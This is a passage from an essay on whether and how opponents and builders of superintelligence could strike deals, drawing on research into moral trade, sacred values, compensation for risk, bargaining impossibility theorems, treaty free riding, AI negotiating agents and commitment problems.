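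In the first survey, respondents also chose their main reason for hesitating. The most common specific concern was that Taylor would not keep the deal, chosen by about 27% of those offered the party-political trade and 23% of those offered the abortion trade. Only 4% said that the party-political trade would betray their beliefs, compared with 12% for the abortion trade.

Before making their choice, some respondents read that members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to agree to it. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions by duties and disappeared among those who judge them by results. This fits experiments in which people recoil from trading away something they hold sacred. Supporters of a bargain over superintelligence might therefore do better not to describe it as political deal-making.

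The surveys are encouraging, but they used imaginary money and the trades required little sacrifice. Respondents gave up a donation that an opponent's donation would have cancelled anyway, and nobody asked them to accept an abortion law they opposed. The closest real attempt, a website called Repledge, planned to cancel Democratic donations against Republican ones in 2012 but never completed a trade. Ord blames unresolved legal questions, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the plan, while Pelc says the commission approved it and the project ran out of money.

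It is also unclear whether moral trade makes opponents like each other more. In an early draft of the study, Pelc found no statistically significant increase in political tolerance after respondents heard that their opponent had agreed to the trade. In the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc writes that the evidence suggests an increase.

Pelc warns that polarisation leaves people with less to trade. When views on religion, the environment and economics all follow party lines, opponents have fewer other causes they can both support. If superintelligence becomes another party issue, Ruth and Dan may find it harder to agree on where to send their money.

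### If nobody may impose a risk of extinction

Now suppose Ruth objects because she believes nobody may impose a risk of extinction on everyone else, whatever the benefits. She expects builders to run a 20% risk of extinction without a deal. They offer to develop superintelligence more slowly, with a 5% risk, if her allies fund medical research. Both figures are invented.

Ruth's principle doesn't obviously forbid this trade. Ord points out that someone with a strict moral rule can't agree to break it, but can often still pay others to break it less. A person who pays a kidnapper to free 15 of 20 hostages has not agreed that the other five should stay. Similarly, Ruth could pay for a lower risk and still say that the remaining 5% risk is wrong.

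Ruth could not accept a deal that required her to give the builders permission. She might be entitled to accept a danger to herself, but the builders would also endanger billions of other people, and she has no right to consent for them. Ord notes that moral trade is guaranteed to improve things only according to the people who make the trade, so no payment to Ruth could make the risk acceptable by her own principle.

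Ruth's answer, like any firm opponent's, also depends on what would happen without a deal. In *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, the philosopher Klemens Kappel (2018) distinguishes pragmatic reasons to compromise from principled ones. The prospect of a race gives Ruth a strong pragmatic reason to accept a lower risk, but if she can block the builders, she would need a principled reason to allow any risk. The philosopher Simon May argues that disagreement never provides one. Kappel thinks it can, because respect for people who disagree may be part of what makes a policy best overall. But even if Kappel is right, Ruth would hardly think that respect for the builders outweighs a 5% chance that everyone dies.

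Ruth and the builders might still agree if the highest risk she would tolerate is very low but above zero. If it were one in a million, for example, they could write that limit into a staged deal and argue about what evidence would meet it. But if she would tolerate no risk at all, the builders could get her permission only by promising a superintelligence that is certain to be safe, which they can't deliver.

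## Objectors who refuse payment or cannot be compensated

Suppose Ruth would tolerate no risk of extinction, and builders offer her money to drop her objection. She might see the offer as an attempt to buy her conscience and oppose them more strongly.

A sacred value, which need not be religious, is one that its holder will not exchange for money. Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues (2020), in *Omission and Compromise*, give human life, rights and health as examples. Builders can't tell from a single refusal whether an objector has a sacred value or just wants a better price. If they raise the offer, they may win over an objector who wanted more money or enrage one who thinks the matter should have no price.

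Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people reacted with moral outrage to trades that put a price on something sacred. *The price of your soul* tested such refusals with real money. Its participants could earn up to $100 by signing away values they had earlier said they held. Signing committed them to nothing, yet most people refused to sell at least one value. Few sellers asked for close to $100, which suggests that a higher limit would have made little difference, though this is weak evidence about what people would do for a life-changing sum.

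### Money and symbolic concessions

Most early studies of sacred values asked North American students about unrealistic situations, and the students' commitments were fairly easy to shift. Some psychologists concluded that the values were only "pseudosacred". Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people with much more at stake: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of these students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

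All the participants in the study opposed the compromises, and some said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify them. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. They included 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes, and more than 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

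The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of three versions of a peace deal. The table shows one set of offers to refugees and how the absolutists among them reacted.

| Version | Terms | Reaction of absolutists |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Palestinians give up the right of return, and there are two states | Anger and support for violent opposition |
| Basic deal with money | The United States and the European Union also give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | More anger and more support for violence |
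| Basic deal with a symbolic concession | Israel also gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank | Less anger and less support for violence |

Settlers and students who were not absolutists became less hostile when the deal included a material benefit. Absolutists in all three groups became more hostile, including in versions where the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

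Among absolutist students, a symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among absolutist settlers, a symbolic Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence by about three quarters. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so the concessions seem to have mattered for their own sake. But Ginges and colleagues measured hostility to hypothetical deals, and a refugee who feels less angry about a deal may still reject it.

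Some leaders reacted in a similar way. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, describes presenting such deals to Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas. Abu Marzouk grew angry at the idea of American aid and said, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an Israeli apology for 1948 would be important "as a beginning" but not enough, because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. He and other Hamas leaders were open to financial compensation for victims if it came with an apology and a token return of refugees. They could accept money as redress for a wrong, though not in exchange for giving up a right. Atran grants that the leaders may have been posturing.

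A less hopeful explanation of why symbolic concessions work is that people may welcome them because they hurt the other side, not because they show respect. Assouline and Trager (2015), in *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, described the same settlement to Palestinians in different ways, and approval depended strongly on whether it sounded like a defeat for Israel. *Concessions for Concession's Sake* reports a similar result among Jewish Israelis, and adds that indignant people want to impose losses on a rival even when they gain nothing themselves.

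Both explanations suggest that builders should make concessions as well as offer compensation. For example, they could publicly accept that no company has the right to gamble with other people's lives, and give up any claim to decide alone. Objectors would see little value in that statement if the builders then carried on as before.

### When sanctions backfire as well

A new technology can become a sacred value, as land and holy places have, without generations of conflict over it, so the lack of such a history does not rule this out for superintelligence. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports an online survey of 1,997 Iranians, 1,418 of whom were asked about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. About 14% of those asked about energy said that Iran should not stop developing it however great the benefits of stopping,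 and 13% of those asked about weapons said the same.

Participants then read about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another threatened Iran with more sanctions if it refused. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, money and threats both reduced approval and increased the anger they expected from other Iranians. Neither made a clear difference among people who held nuclear weapons sacred.

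This only partly replicates the 2007 result. The $40 billion did not win over Iranians without a sacred value either, whereas material benefits had softened opposition among non-absolutists in the earlier study. The contrast between energy and weapons is also uncertain. Only 75 people held weapons sacred, which may be too few to detect an effect, and a direct statistical comparison of the two experiments was inconclusive.

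Dehghani and colleagues suggest that nuclear energy had become a matter of sovereignty. Participants linked it to religious duty, national value and respect from other countries more closely than they linked weapons to these things. People who held the programme sacred were also more likely to prefer the flag of the Islamic Republic, so this small group may have had disproportionate influence for its size.

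Leading in AI could come to matter in the same way in China or the United States. If it did, Goldstein and Salib's proposed threat to restrict trade might harden Chinese opposition to a pacing deal, and so might a large payment. Negotiators could reduce this risk by offering equal status in the agreement, such as joint leadership of the body that runs it, before discussing money.

### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

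Offering money can also put off people who were willing to agree without it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository there, and 50.8% said yes. They then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to compensate residents, and support fell to 24.6%. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that support fell from 41.0% to 27.4% in another survey of 206 residents. The offers ran to thousands of dollars per person, and their size made no difference.

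Frey and Oberholzer-Gee published the results in 1997 and explained them as crowding-out, in which a payment weakens a person's other reasons for acting. Switzerland already had nuclear waste and had to put it somewhere, so many residents may have thought it their duty to accept it. The offer of payment made residents think about price instead of duty, and many decided that the price was too low or that accepting the waste should not be a matter of money.

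The offer may instead have made residents suspect that the site was dangerous. A resident who trusted the engineers could reasonably ask why the government would pay thousands of dollars to people living near a safe site. The economists found little sign that residents saw higher compensation as evidence of greater danger. That counts against this explanation, though people don't always know what changed their minds.

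Residents might also have been holding out for a larger payment, but almost nobody who had refused accepted when the economists raised their offers. The results are also harder to interpret because the same people answered both questions. Someone who had just agreed out of civic duty may have been insulted by an offer of money a moment later, and a person who heard about the payment from the start might have reacted differently.

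Other evidence is mixed. *Incentives and Siting Process for RW Facilities*, a report on radioactive waste, cites a 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin in which incentives seemed to increase support for a site, though the evidence was limited. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevada residents for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*. Residents' willingness to accept a repository depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site.

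Crowding-out may be a smaller problem for superintelligence than it was for Swiss nuclear waste, because few people would accept superintelligence out of civic duty. The warning effect could be larger, because several heads of AI companies have already said that the technology might be catastrophic, and paying people to live with the danger would suggest that they meant it. An ownership share might seem less like danger money, since people usually receive one because they have a claim on the profits.

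Describing what the money would do may also help. Di Battista and colleagues cite research in which seemingly absolute opposition to selling human organs fell substantially when people heard that the sales would save many lives. Dan might refuse money for himself but accept a donation to health charities.

### Fifty-five deals that both sides preferred

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) found 55 packages that satisfied both peoples on average, even if many Israelis and Palestinians reject money for what they hold sacred. The researchers interviewed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in spring 2022, before the war that began in October 2023.

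They divided the conflict into eight issues, including settlements, Palestinian statehood, holy sites, prisoners and water. For each issue, a deal either left things as they were or made one specified change, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. That was too many to rank, so each participant received cards describing eight of them. Participants ranked four cards from best to worst, then inserted the others one at a time. Finally, they placed a ninth card, the status quo, in the same ranking.

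The researchers used these rankings to estimate how much each people valued each change on average. They could then add up the values for any of the 256 deals, including those a particular participant had never seen. A deal counted as mutually acceptable if its total exceeded that of the status quo for both peoples.

All 55 acceptable deals included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change that Israelis valued most. Palestinians most wanted Israel to freeze settlement building. The researchers also used Nash's solution to look for the best deals for both sides together. The top deal combined recognition with free movement, unrestricted access to holy sites and the release of some prisoners. It left settlement building, jurisdiction, the two capitals and water rights unchanged.

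These results conflict less with the 2007 study than they first appear to. No deal worked for Israelis without recognition, which requires no payment or change of borders. The packages also let people gain on some issues while leaving others unchanged, and none of the eight issues was a cash payment. Money can help in other conflicts. Cavatorta and colleagues cite research on Cyprus in which direct benefits such as compensation increased support for an agreement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots.

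But the method could easily miss sacred values, because it assumes that people will trade any issue against the others. It also relies on averages. If 70 people out of 100 value a deal at 3 and the other 30 value it at −5, the average is 0.6, so the deal counts as acceptable even though 30 people strongly oppose it. In the actual survey, 25% of Israelis preferred the status quo to all eight deals they saw.

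Israelis who had been victims of the conflict, or knew someone who had, were also less willing to compromise. Among them, 23 deals were mutually acceptable, compared with 99 among other Israelis. (The paper's conclusion gives 29 instead of 23.) If a serious AI accident had a similar effect, bargains might be harder to reach afterward.

### What to ask about superintelligence

Polls about superintelligence usually ask whether people support it, which reveals little about the terms they might accept. In a poll of American adults published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines people who might agree to a staged deal with people who would reject every stage, and it doesn't show whether a dividend would change anyone's answer.

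A study like Cavatorta and colleagues' could separate these groups. It might offer packages with six parts, which would make 2⁶ = 64 combinations:

| Issue | Without a change | With a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Companies decide when to train stronger models | Outside testers must approve each step |
| Final step | Companies and governments decide | Voters decide whether anyone may build superintelligence |
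| Money | No payment | Every adult receives a yearly dividend |
| Human decisions | No special limits | Only humans may judge trials or order attacks |
| Medicine | Companies set the price of new treatments | Everyone can get new treatments at cost |
| Responsibility | Companies make no statement | Companies accept that they have no right to impose the risk |

The card for no agreement would be the hardest to write, because people disagree about what will happen to AI without a deal, whereas Israelis and Palestinians could all see the status quo. The researchers could tell some participants to assume a race and others to assume an enforced ban, then compare their rankings. This would show how many objectors accept a package only to avoid a race.

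The study should also ask participants beforehand whether any benefit could justify building superintelligence, as Ginges and colleagues did for land and the right of return. If the dividend makes packages less popular among those who say no, negotiators should leave it out of any offer to them. The study should also ask Dan's allies whether any benefit could justify delay, since they may hold saving lives just as sacred. For both groups, the researchers should report the average score and how many people reject every package.

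### Nozick on harm, risk and prohibition

Even a person willing to take money may face a danger too great for any sum to compensate. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why a society should not let people harm each other as long as they compensate their victims.

Nozick objected to a rule that permits harming people as long as they are compensated, partly because it would cause fear. If anyone could break your arm and pay for it afterwards, you would worry about it even if nobody ever did, and nobody would compensate you for the worry. He also objected to how the rule divides the gains. He defined full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than without the harm. In bargaining terms, the victim receives only the default and the person who does the harm takes the whole surplus, whereas a victim whose consent was necessary could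 have asked for a share. Nozick also pointed out that such a rule could not permit injuries that no payment can make good.

Nozick found risk harder to deal with. A society that forbade every action that might injure someone would have to forbid driving. But if it allowed any risk as long as the victims were paid, people would again live in fear. He did not find a probability at which imposing a risk begins to violate someone's rights.

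Nozick also considered the people whom a ban would restrict. Suppose a society forbids a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure. Nozick argued that those who gain safety from the ban must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with his taxi fares, because he may never have hurt anyone and nearly everyone else drives. Nozick did not extend this to someone who plays Russian roulette on other people or uses an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, since most people don't normally do these things.

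Building superintelligence is much more like the manufacturing process than like driving, so on Nozick's principle the public could ban it without owing AI companies compensation. The public might owe something to a small business that lost ordinary AI tools its competitors could still use. Nozick would give little to a company that announced a dangerous project only to be paid to cancel it. In his similar example, a neighbour threatens to put up a building he doesn't want so that you will pay him not to. Nozick thought such a deal leaves you no better off than if the neighbour had left you alone.

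This is an argument about what people deserve, and companies that can block a ban may still demand more. Many supporters of superintelligence would also reject the comparison with Russian roulette. They could say that a dangerous factory mostly benefits its owner, while superintelligence might cure diseases for everyone. The comparison is stronger if the people at risk expect few of those benefits or would never have accepted the risk to get them.

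### Paying before a possible extinction

When a dangerous product kills someone, a court can order the manufacturer to pay the family. If superintelligence killed everyone, no one would be left to order, pay or receive compensation, so builders would have to compensate people beforehand. The optimist in a bet on extinction also pays in advance, but the pessimist has to repay the money if humanity survives, while people compensated by builders would keep it.

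To see what such compensation would have to achieve, suppose a woman values the life she expects without superintelligence at 100 and death at 0. Building it carries a 5% risk of killing everyone. She is no worse off by her own judgement if

0.95 × (value of her life if humanity survives) ≥ 100

so her life would have to be worth at least 105.3. Money now and better medicine later might achieve that. At a 30% risk, the figure rises to 142.9. If no amount of wealth or health could make her life worth more than 150, then nothing could compensate her for a risk above one in three.

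Now suppose she also cares about what would be lost if humanity ended, including her children's lives, and values extinction at −1,000. Even a life worth 150 would not make up for a 5% risk, because 0.95 × 150 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 92.5, which is below 100. The highest risk she could accept with any compensation the builders could offer is about 4.3%. Unlike Ruth, she has no objection in principle to taking payment, but they have nothing good enough to give her.

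Compensation would be very expensive even for people who could be compensated with money. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, compensating someone for a 5% risk of death would take $650,000, and compensating 340 million Americans would take about $220 trillion, more than seven times annual US economic output. This is probably an underestimate, because the agencies' values are based largely on small risks, such as the extra pay workers receive for slightly more dangerous jobs. People generally want more for each additional percentage point of risk as the danger grows, since they are less likely to be alive to enjoy the money.

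Builders could not raise such a sum before superintelligence existed. They could instead promise survivors a share of its profits, which would count as compensation for people who believed them. But the people most afraid of superintelligence would value that promise least, because they think they are unlikely to collect.

Children and people not yet born could not agree to the payment. The Nevada residents worried especially about future generations, and a payment to people alive today does not compensate those who come later.

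Builders might do better to spend their money on lowering the risk. If they could reduce it from 5% to 1%, the woman who values extinction at −1,000 would need a life worth about 111, which is within the limit of 150, instead of about 158. She would also have to believe the 1% figure, and Ruth would still refuse.

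## Why agreement gets harder as more parties must consent

The terms that would satisfy the woman who values extinction at −1,000 depend on a number that only she knows. If she told the builders −2,000 instead, they would have to lower the risk further or pay her more, and they could not show that she was exaggerating. Compensation should match each objector's loss, but objectors gain by overstating that loss. Counterfactual trust in a moral trade raises the same problem, because no inspector can check the relevant fact.

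With one objector, this spoils some deals. With thousands, it can prevent almost all of them.

### Two parties who could both gain

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer bargaining over a single object. Here the objector is the seller, the builder is the buyer, and the object is the objector's consent. They made these assumptions:

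- Each party knows its own value for the object. It knows only the range in which the other's value lies and how likely each value is.
- The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether a deal is worthwhile.
- The values are independent, so a party's own value tells it nothing about the other's.
- Both parties care only about their average gain, and either can walk away if it expects to lose.
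- No outsider adds money.

They proved that under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can produce a deal every time the builder would gain more than the objector would lose. An objector with a small loss can pretend it is large, and a builder with a large gain can pretend it is small, so the procedure must let both of them profit from being honest. Together, those profits add up to more than the deals are worth.

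For example, suppose the objector's loss and the builder's gain can each be anything from $0 to $12 million, with every amount equally likely. Each writes down a price. If the builder's price is at least as high as the objector's, they make a deal at the average of the two. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out how rational people would play this game. The objector asks for two-thirds of the loss plus $3 million, and the builder offers two-thirds of the gain plus $1 million. An objector who would lose $6 million therefore asks for $7 million, while a builder who would gain $7.5 million offers $6 million, so they fail to agree even though a deal would have created a surplus of $1.5 million.

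In this game, the two parties make a deal only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least $3 million. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, which account for only 16% of the possible surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better here on average. To secure every worthwhile deal, an outsider would have to put in at least $2 million each time the parties bargained, which is as much as they could gain on average.

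The theorem has exceptions. If the loss can only be 1 or 4 and the gain only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. But if there is even a small chance of any value in between, no procedure can guarantee this.

### Ten objectors

Suppose a project needs the consent of ten objectors. Each would lose either 1 or 3, with equal chance, and only that person knows which. The builders can afford to pay each objector 2.5. The average loss is 2, so the project is worth doing on average, and it remains worth doing unless eight or more of the ten would lose 3, which happens about 5% of the time.

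Suppose the builders have 25 to divide among ten people, each of whom is independently as likely to lose 1 as to lose 3. If the builders offer everyone 2.5, anyone who would lose 3 refuses. All ten accept only if each would lose only 1, and the chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An offer of 3 would satisfy everyone, but it would cost 30, which is more than the builders have.

The builders could try paying less to objectors who admit to a loss of 1. Let a be the chance that the project goes ahead when an objector reports a loss of 1, and b the chance when the objector reports 3. Someone who would lose 3 needs an average payment of at least 3b. Someone who would lose 1 could claim to lose 3 and make an average profit of 2b, so the builders must pay that person at least a + 2b on average to report honestly. Each kind of objector is equally likely, so the minimum average cost per objector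 is 0.5a + 2.5b. The builders have 2.5 per objector each time the project goes ahead, or 1.25a + 1.25b on average, so they can afford the scheme only if b is no more than 0.6a.

So each report of a large loss must cut the project's chances by at least 40%. With ten objectors, the builders can meet this requirement by cancelling the project if six or more people report a loss of 3, and about half the time if exactly five do. The project then goes ahead 49% of the time, and no scheme that breaks even on average can do better. With a hundred objectors, one report makes little difference to the project's chances unless the builders cancel it almost every time. Even under the best scheme, it goes ahead less than 2% of the time, although it is now almost certain to be worth doing.

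Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person's gain or loss is known only to them and is independent of everyone else's. They proved that, under very mild further conditions, the chance that the group says yes when it should falls to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which a project fails even though everybody knows it is worth doing.

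These examples are a serious problem for Coase's argument that people who can bargain at no cost will reach the best outcome, because the deals fail even though bargaining costs nothing.

The assumption of independent losses matters, though. In *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, Pesendorfer (1998) showed that large groups can do much better when losses tend to rise and fall together. His example was factories that emit CFCs, since news about the ozone layer would change many people's opinions at once. A mediator can then judge how plausible one person's claim is by comparing it with everyone else's. In the most profitable scheme for the factory, people with large losses receive money only if everyone reports a large loss. Someone with a small loss thinks this is unlikely, so they have little reason to lie.

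People's losses from superintelligence would be partly linked, because they depend on how dangerous it is. But people who see the same evidence still disagree about the danger, and some object on moral grounds that evidence doesn't affect, which weakens the link. The payments are also hard to defend. A person with a large loss would have a tiny chance of an enormous sum but would usually get nothing, and someone afraid for her children's lives would hardly consider that compensation.

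### States that stay outside

Holding out is a problem when a deal needs everyone's consent. Treaties usually don't need unanimous consent, which creates the opposite problem, free riding. A state can refuse to join and benefit from other states' restraint without restraining itself.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how many states would stay in a treaty that no court can enforce. Suppose each of ten states can give up 5 by showing restraint, which gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all ten show restraint, each gains 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. But a state that leaves while the other nine continue gets 9 × 2 = 18. The nine can't credibly threaten to abandon the treaty in response, because each still gains 13 by keeping it.

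A treaty between three of the states is more stable. Each member gains only 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, the remaining two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left gets nothing. So all three stay, and the seven outsiders get 6 each without doing anything.

The result changes if restraint is more expensive:

| | Restraint costs 5 | Restraint costs 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to each state if all ten join | 15 | 1 |
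| Fewest members for whom the treaty is worthwhile | 3 | 10 |
| Number of states that will stay in | 3 | 10 |

When restraint costs 19, all ten stay because the treaty would collapse if any one of them left, but the treaty is then hardly worth having. Barrett proved that this pattern is general in his model. Depending on the problem, even three countries may be too many for full cooperation, or 200 may manage it, but cooperation on that scale lasts only when the total gains are small. Barrett had already found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

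Superintelligence differs from pollution in ways that make agreement both easier and harder. Few states could build it, so few would need to hold back. But if one of them went ahead, the restraint of all the others might be worthless, whereas nine countries that cut their emissions still achieve something if a tenth doesn't. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would have no reason to stay out of a treaty and build it, but one that expected to gain by building it first would have a better chance of doing so if its rivals had agreed to hold back.

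If China stopped in return for money, every country would be safer whether or not it had contributed. States with no chance of building superintelligence could therefore free ride by leaving the payments to others, as most governments did with Ecuador's oil offer.

### Remedies and their prices

Standard payments give people no reason to exaggerate, because everyone in the same category receives the same amount whatever they report. But some people get more than they lose and others get less. In the two-party example, a fixed price of $6 million would capture 75% of the possible surplus, compared with 84% for the best procedure. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that a suitable fixed price captures at least half the surplus if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. So fixed prices work tolerably well between two parties, but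 they work less well among ten objectors who must all agree, where the flat offer of 2.5 was also a standard payment.

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. If the first ten-state treaty required all ten, each state would choose between 15 and nothing, so each should join. This works only if the others would abandon the treaty when one state refused. Nine states that could gain 13 each by going ahead would be tempted to drop the clause. If they kept it, every state would have a veto and could hold out for payment instead of free riding. A clause requiring both the United States and China to join an AI agreement would be more credible, since the treaty would achieve little if either stayed out.

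Members can also penalise states that stay out. Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its limits on trade with non-members, which the Kyoto climate treaty lacked. *Earth stewardship* describes a gentler proposal by the economist William Nordhaus, in which members of a climate agreement would give each other trade benefits denied to outsiders. MacAskill's project for building AGI would go further and cut AI-related trade with states that refused its terms. Any of these measures would attract members, but some would join only to avoid being shut out.

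Another remedy is to start with a few powerful states. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a model of climate treaties in which negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help. An AI agreement could start with two governments. They could bargain faster than 190, and each would know that the deal would fail if the other left. But everyone else would face whatever danger remained without having agreed to it or received anything for it.

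The parties could also drop unanimity. If at least five of the ten objectors had to accept, the project would go ahead 62% of the time instead of once in 1,024. People who would lose 3 and received 2.5 would end up only 0.5 worse off, instead of losing the full 3 in an ordinary vote without compensation. But builders who needed only five acceptances would have no reason to offer 2.5, because an offer slightly above 1 would win over the same people. Those who would lose 3 would then end up almost 2 worse off. A rule that fixed the payment in advance could prevent this, but it would not help Ruth, whom no payment can satisfy.

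These last two remedies override a minority, which bargaining was supposed to avoid. A treaty between two governments may even override a majority. Both remedies can still improve on a single yes-or-no decision if the people they override get money, inspections or a slower pace in return. But supporters could no longer defend such a deal by saying that everyone had agreed to it.

### Could AI do the bargaining?

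Several people have recently argued that AI will make bargaining much easier. *The Coasean Singularity?* describes AI agents that search, negotiate and make deals for people. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already drastically reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements.

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) is the most ambitious version. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail. A delivery truck's agent would see a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or take another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and set a price.

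In an earlier example, millions of objectors had no way to collect $3.5 billion to pay builders to slow down. Agents could find these objectors and collect the money at very little cost. But each objector could still tell their agent to contribute nothing and let the others pay.

Krier proposes a "bargaining club" to address holding out. Homeowners who might object to a new building each privately enter the least they would accept, and software turns these figures into one offer to the developer. He argues that nobody gains by padding their figure, because everyone receives the same price. But if the price has to satisfy every member, the highest figure sets it, so whoever enters that figure can raise the price by padding it. Even if everyone were honest, the ten objectors would have to be paid 3 each unless all of them had the smaller loss, so the club would fail exactly as often as the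 flat offer.

Krier's other remedies penalize refusal. People who repeatedly name very high figures would lose voting weight or pay a fee based on what they claim, and a coalition that blocked a project would have to reimburse everyone who would have gained from it. These penalties would discourage exaggeration, but they would also fall on people who object sincerely. If supporters expected superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars, Ruth's allies could owe them trillions for blocking it. The theorems don't apply to Krier's scheme because it drops one of their conditions, that nobody has to take part in a deal that leaves them worse off.

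Experiments so far show that AI agents can bargain, but over much easier things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more on average and saved buyers $2.45, while the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair. If governments or citizens bargained over superintelligence this way, those with worse agents might consent to poor terms without realising it. AI companies would also be supplying the agents on both sides, even though the dispute would be about those companies.

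Imas and Krishnan tested how well agents trade as their number grows. Each agent started with one good and wanted another. With 8 to 12 agents bartering, fewer than half the trades succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly, and agents that could issue IOUs never turned them into money. When the researchers gave them an exchange with money, every trade succeeded. Newer models may barter better, but the large improvement came from changing the rules rather than the model. None of the agents could veto the others' trades, so even the exchange avoided the problem that the ten objectors faced.

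Making bargaining easier can also make it easier to exaggerate. A reader who replied to Krier on the Cosmos Institute's blog pointed out that some of the effort and expense of bargaining is useful, because a person's willingness to bear it shows how much they care. Someone who travels to a hearing probably minds more than someone whose agent files an objection automatically. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, the economist Bryan (2025) expects people to hide information from agents when doing so benefits them. He also asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that no human could understand, and how anyone would know that an agent represented the party it claimed to.

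AI might help more as a mediator than as a negotiator. If both sides trusted a system to question an objector in confidence and report only how much they would lose, the loss would no longer be entirely private, and the theorems would not apply in the same way. But people with small losses would have reason to refuse the interview, and many people don't know what sum, if any, would compensate them for a risk to their children.

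Agents also can't decide who has to pay whom. Krier told Benzell and Fradkin in the interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM* that the assignment of rights is "deeply political" and suggested starting with the rights people already have. For superintelligence, that starting point would currently favour builders.

Krier argues that the state should prohibit anything that lets one actor threaten civilisation, rather than leave it to bargaining, because nobody can put a price on that danger. Someone who thinks superintelligence is that dangerous could accept everything else in his essay and still want a ban. He says only that agents might "one day" help with disputes between states. The United States and China can already afford all the negotiators they need, so cheaper ones would do little to bring them closer to a deal.

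## Keeping promises when power shifts

Suppose the United States and China have found terms that both prefer to a race, and neither is hiding anything. The agreement could still fail because of a commitment problem, which arises when one party will later be strong enough to break a deal and gain by doing so.

The idea comes from the study of war. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division would usually leave both better off than a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. They may exaggerate their strength and determination, much as objectors may exaggerate their losses. But even states that agree about the facts may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, because no court can enforce it.

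Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of commitment problem to one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that is strong today but expects to weaken will accept a deal only if it gets at least as much as it could secure by fighting now. Its rival can promise that much, but will want to break the promise once it is the stronger of the two. Powell explains that the declining state foresees this and uses its power while it still has it. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both states would prefer a guarantee to a damaging fight, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless.

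### Why a good deal can fail

In this invented example, objectors can still stop builders today, perhaps by forcing through a ban, cutting off their chips or going to war. The future is worth 100 if nobody fights. A fight would destroy 30 of that, leaving objectors with 30 and builders with 40. Once builders have superintelligence, objectors could make them hand over only 5. Builders can hand over at most 15 today.

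| | Objectors | Builders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectors fight now | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Builders pay 15 now, promise 25 later and break the promise | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Builders pay 15 now, promise 25 later and keep the promise | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Both sides would do better if builders kept a promise to share than if the two sides fought. But objectors know that once superintelligence exists, builders could hand over 5 instead of the promised 25. Objectors can then count on only 15 + 5 = 20, less than the 30 they would get by fighting, so they fight, and builders get 40 instead of the 60 they would gladly have accepted.

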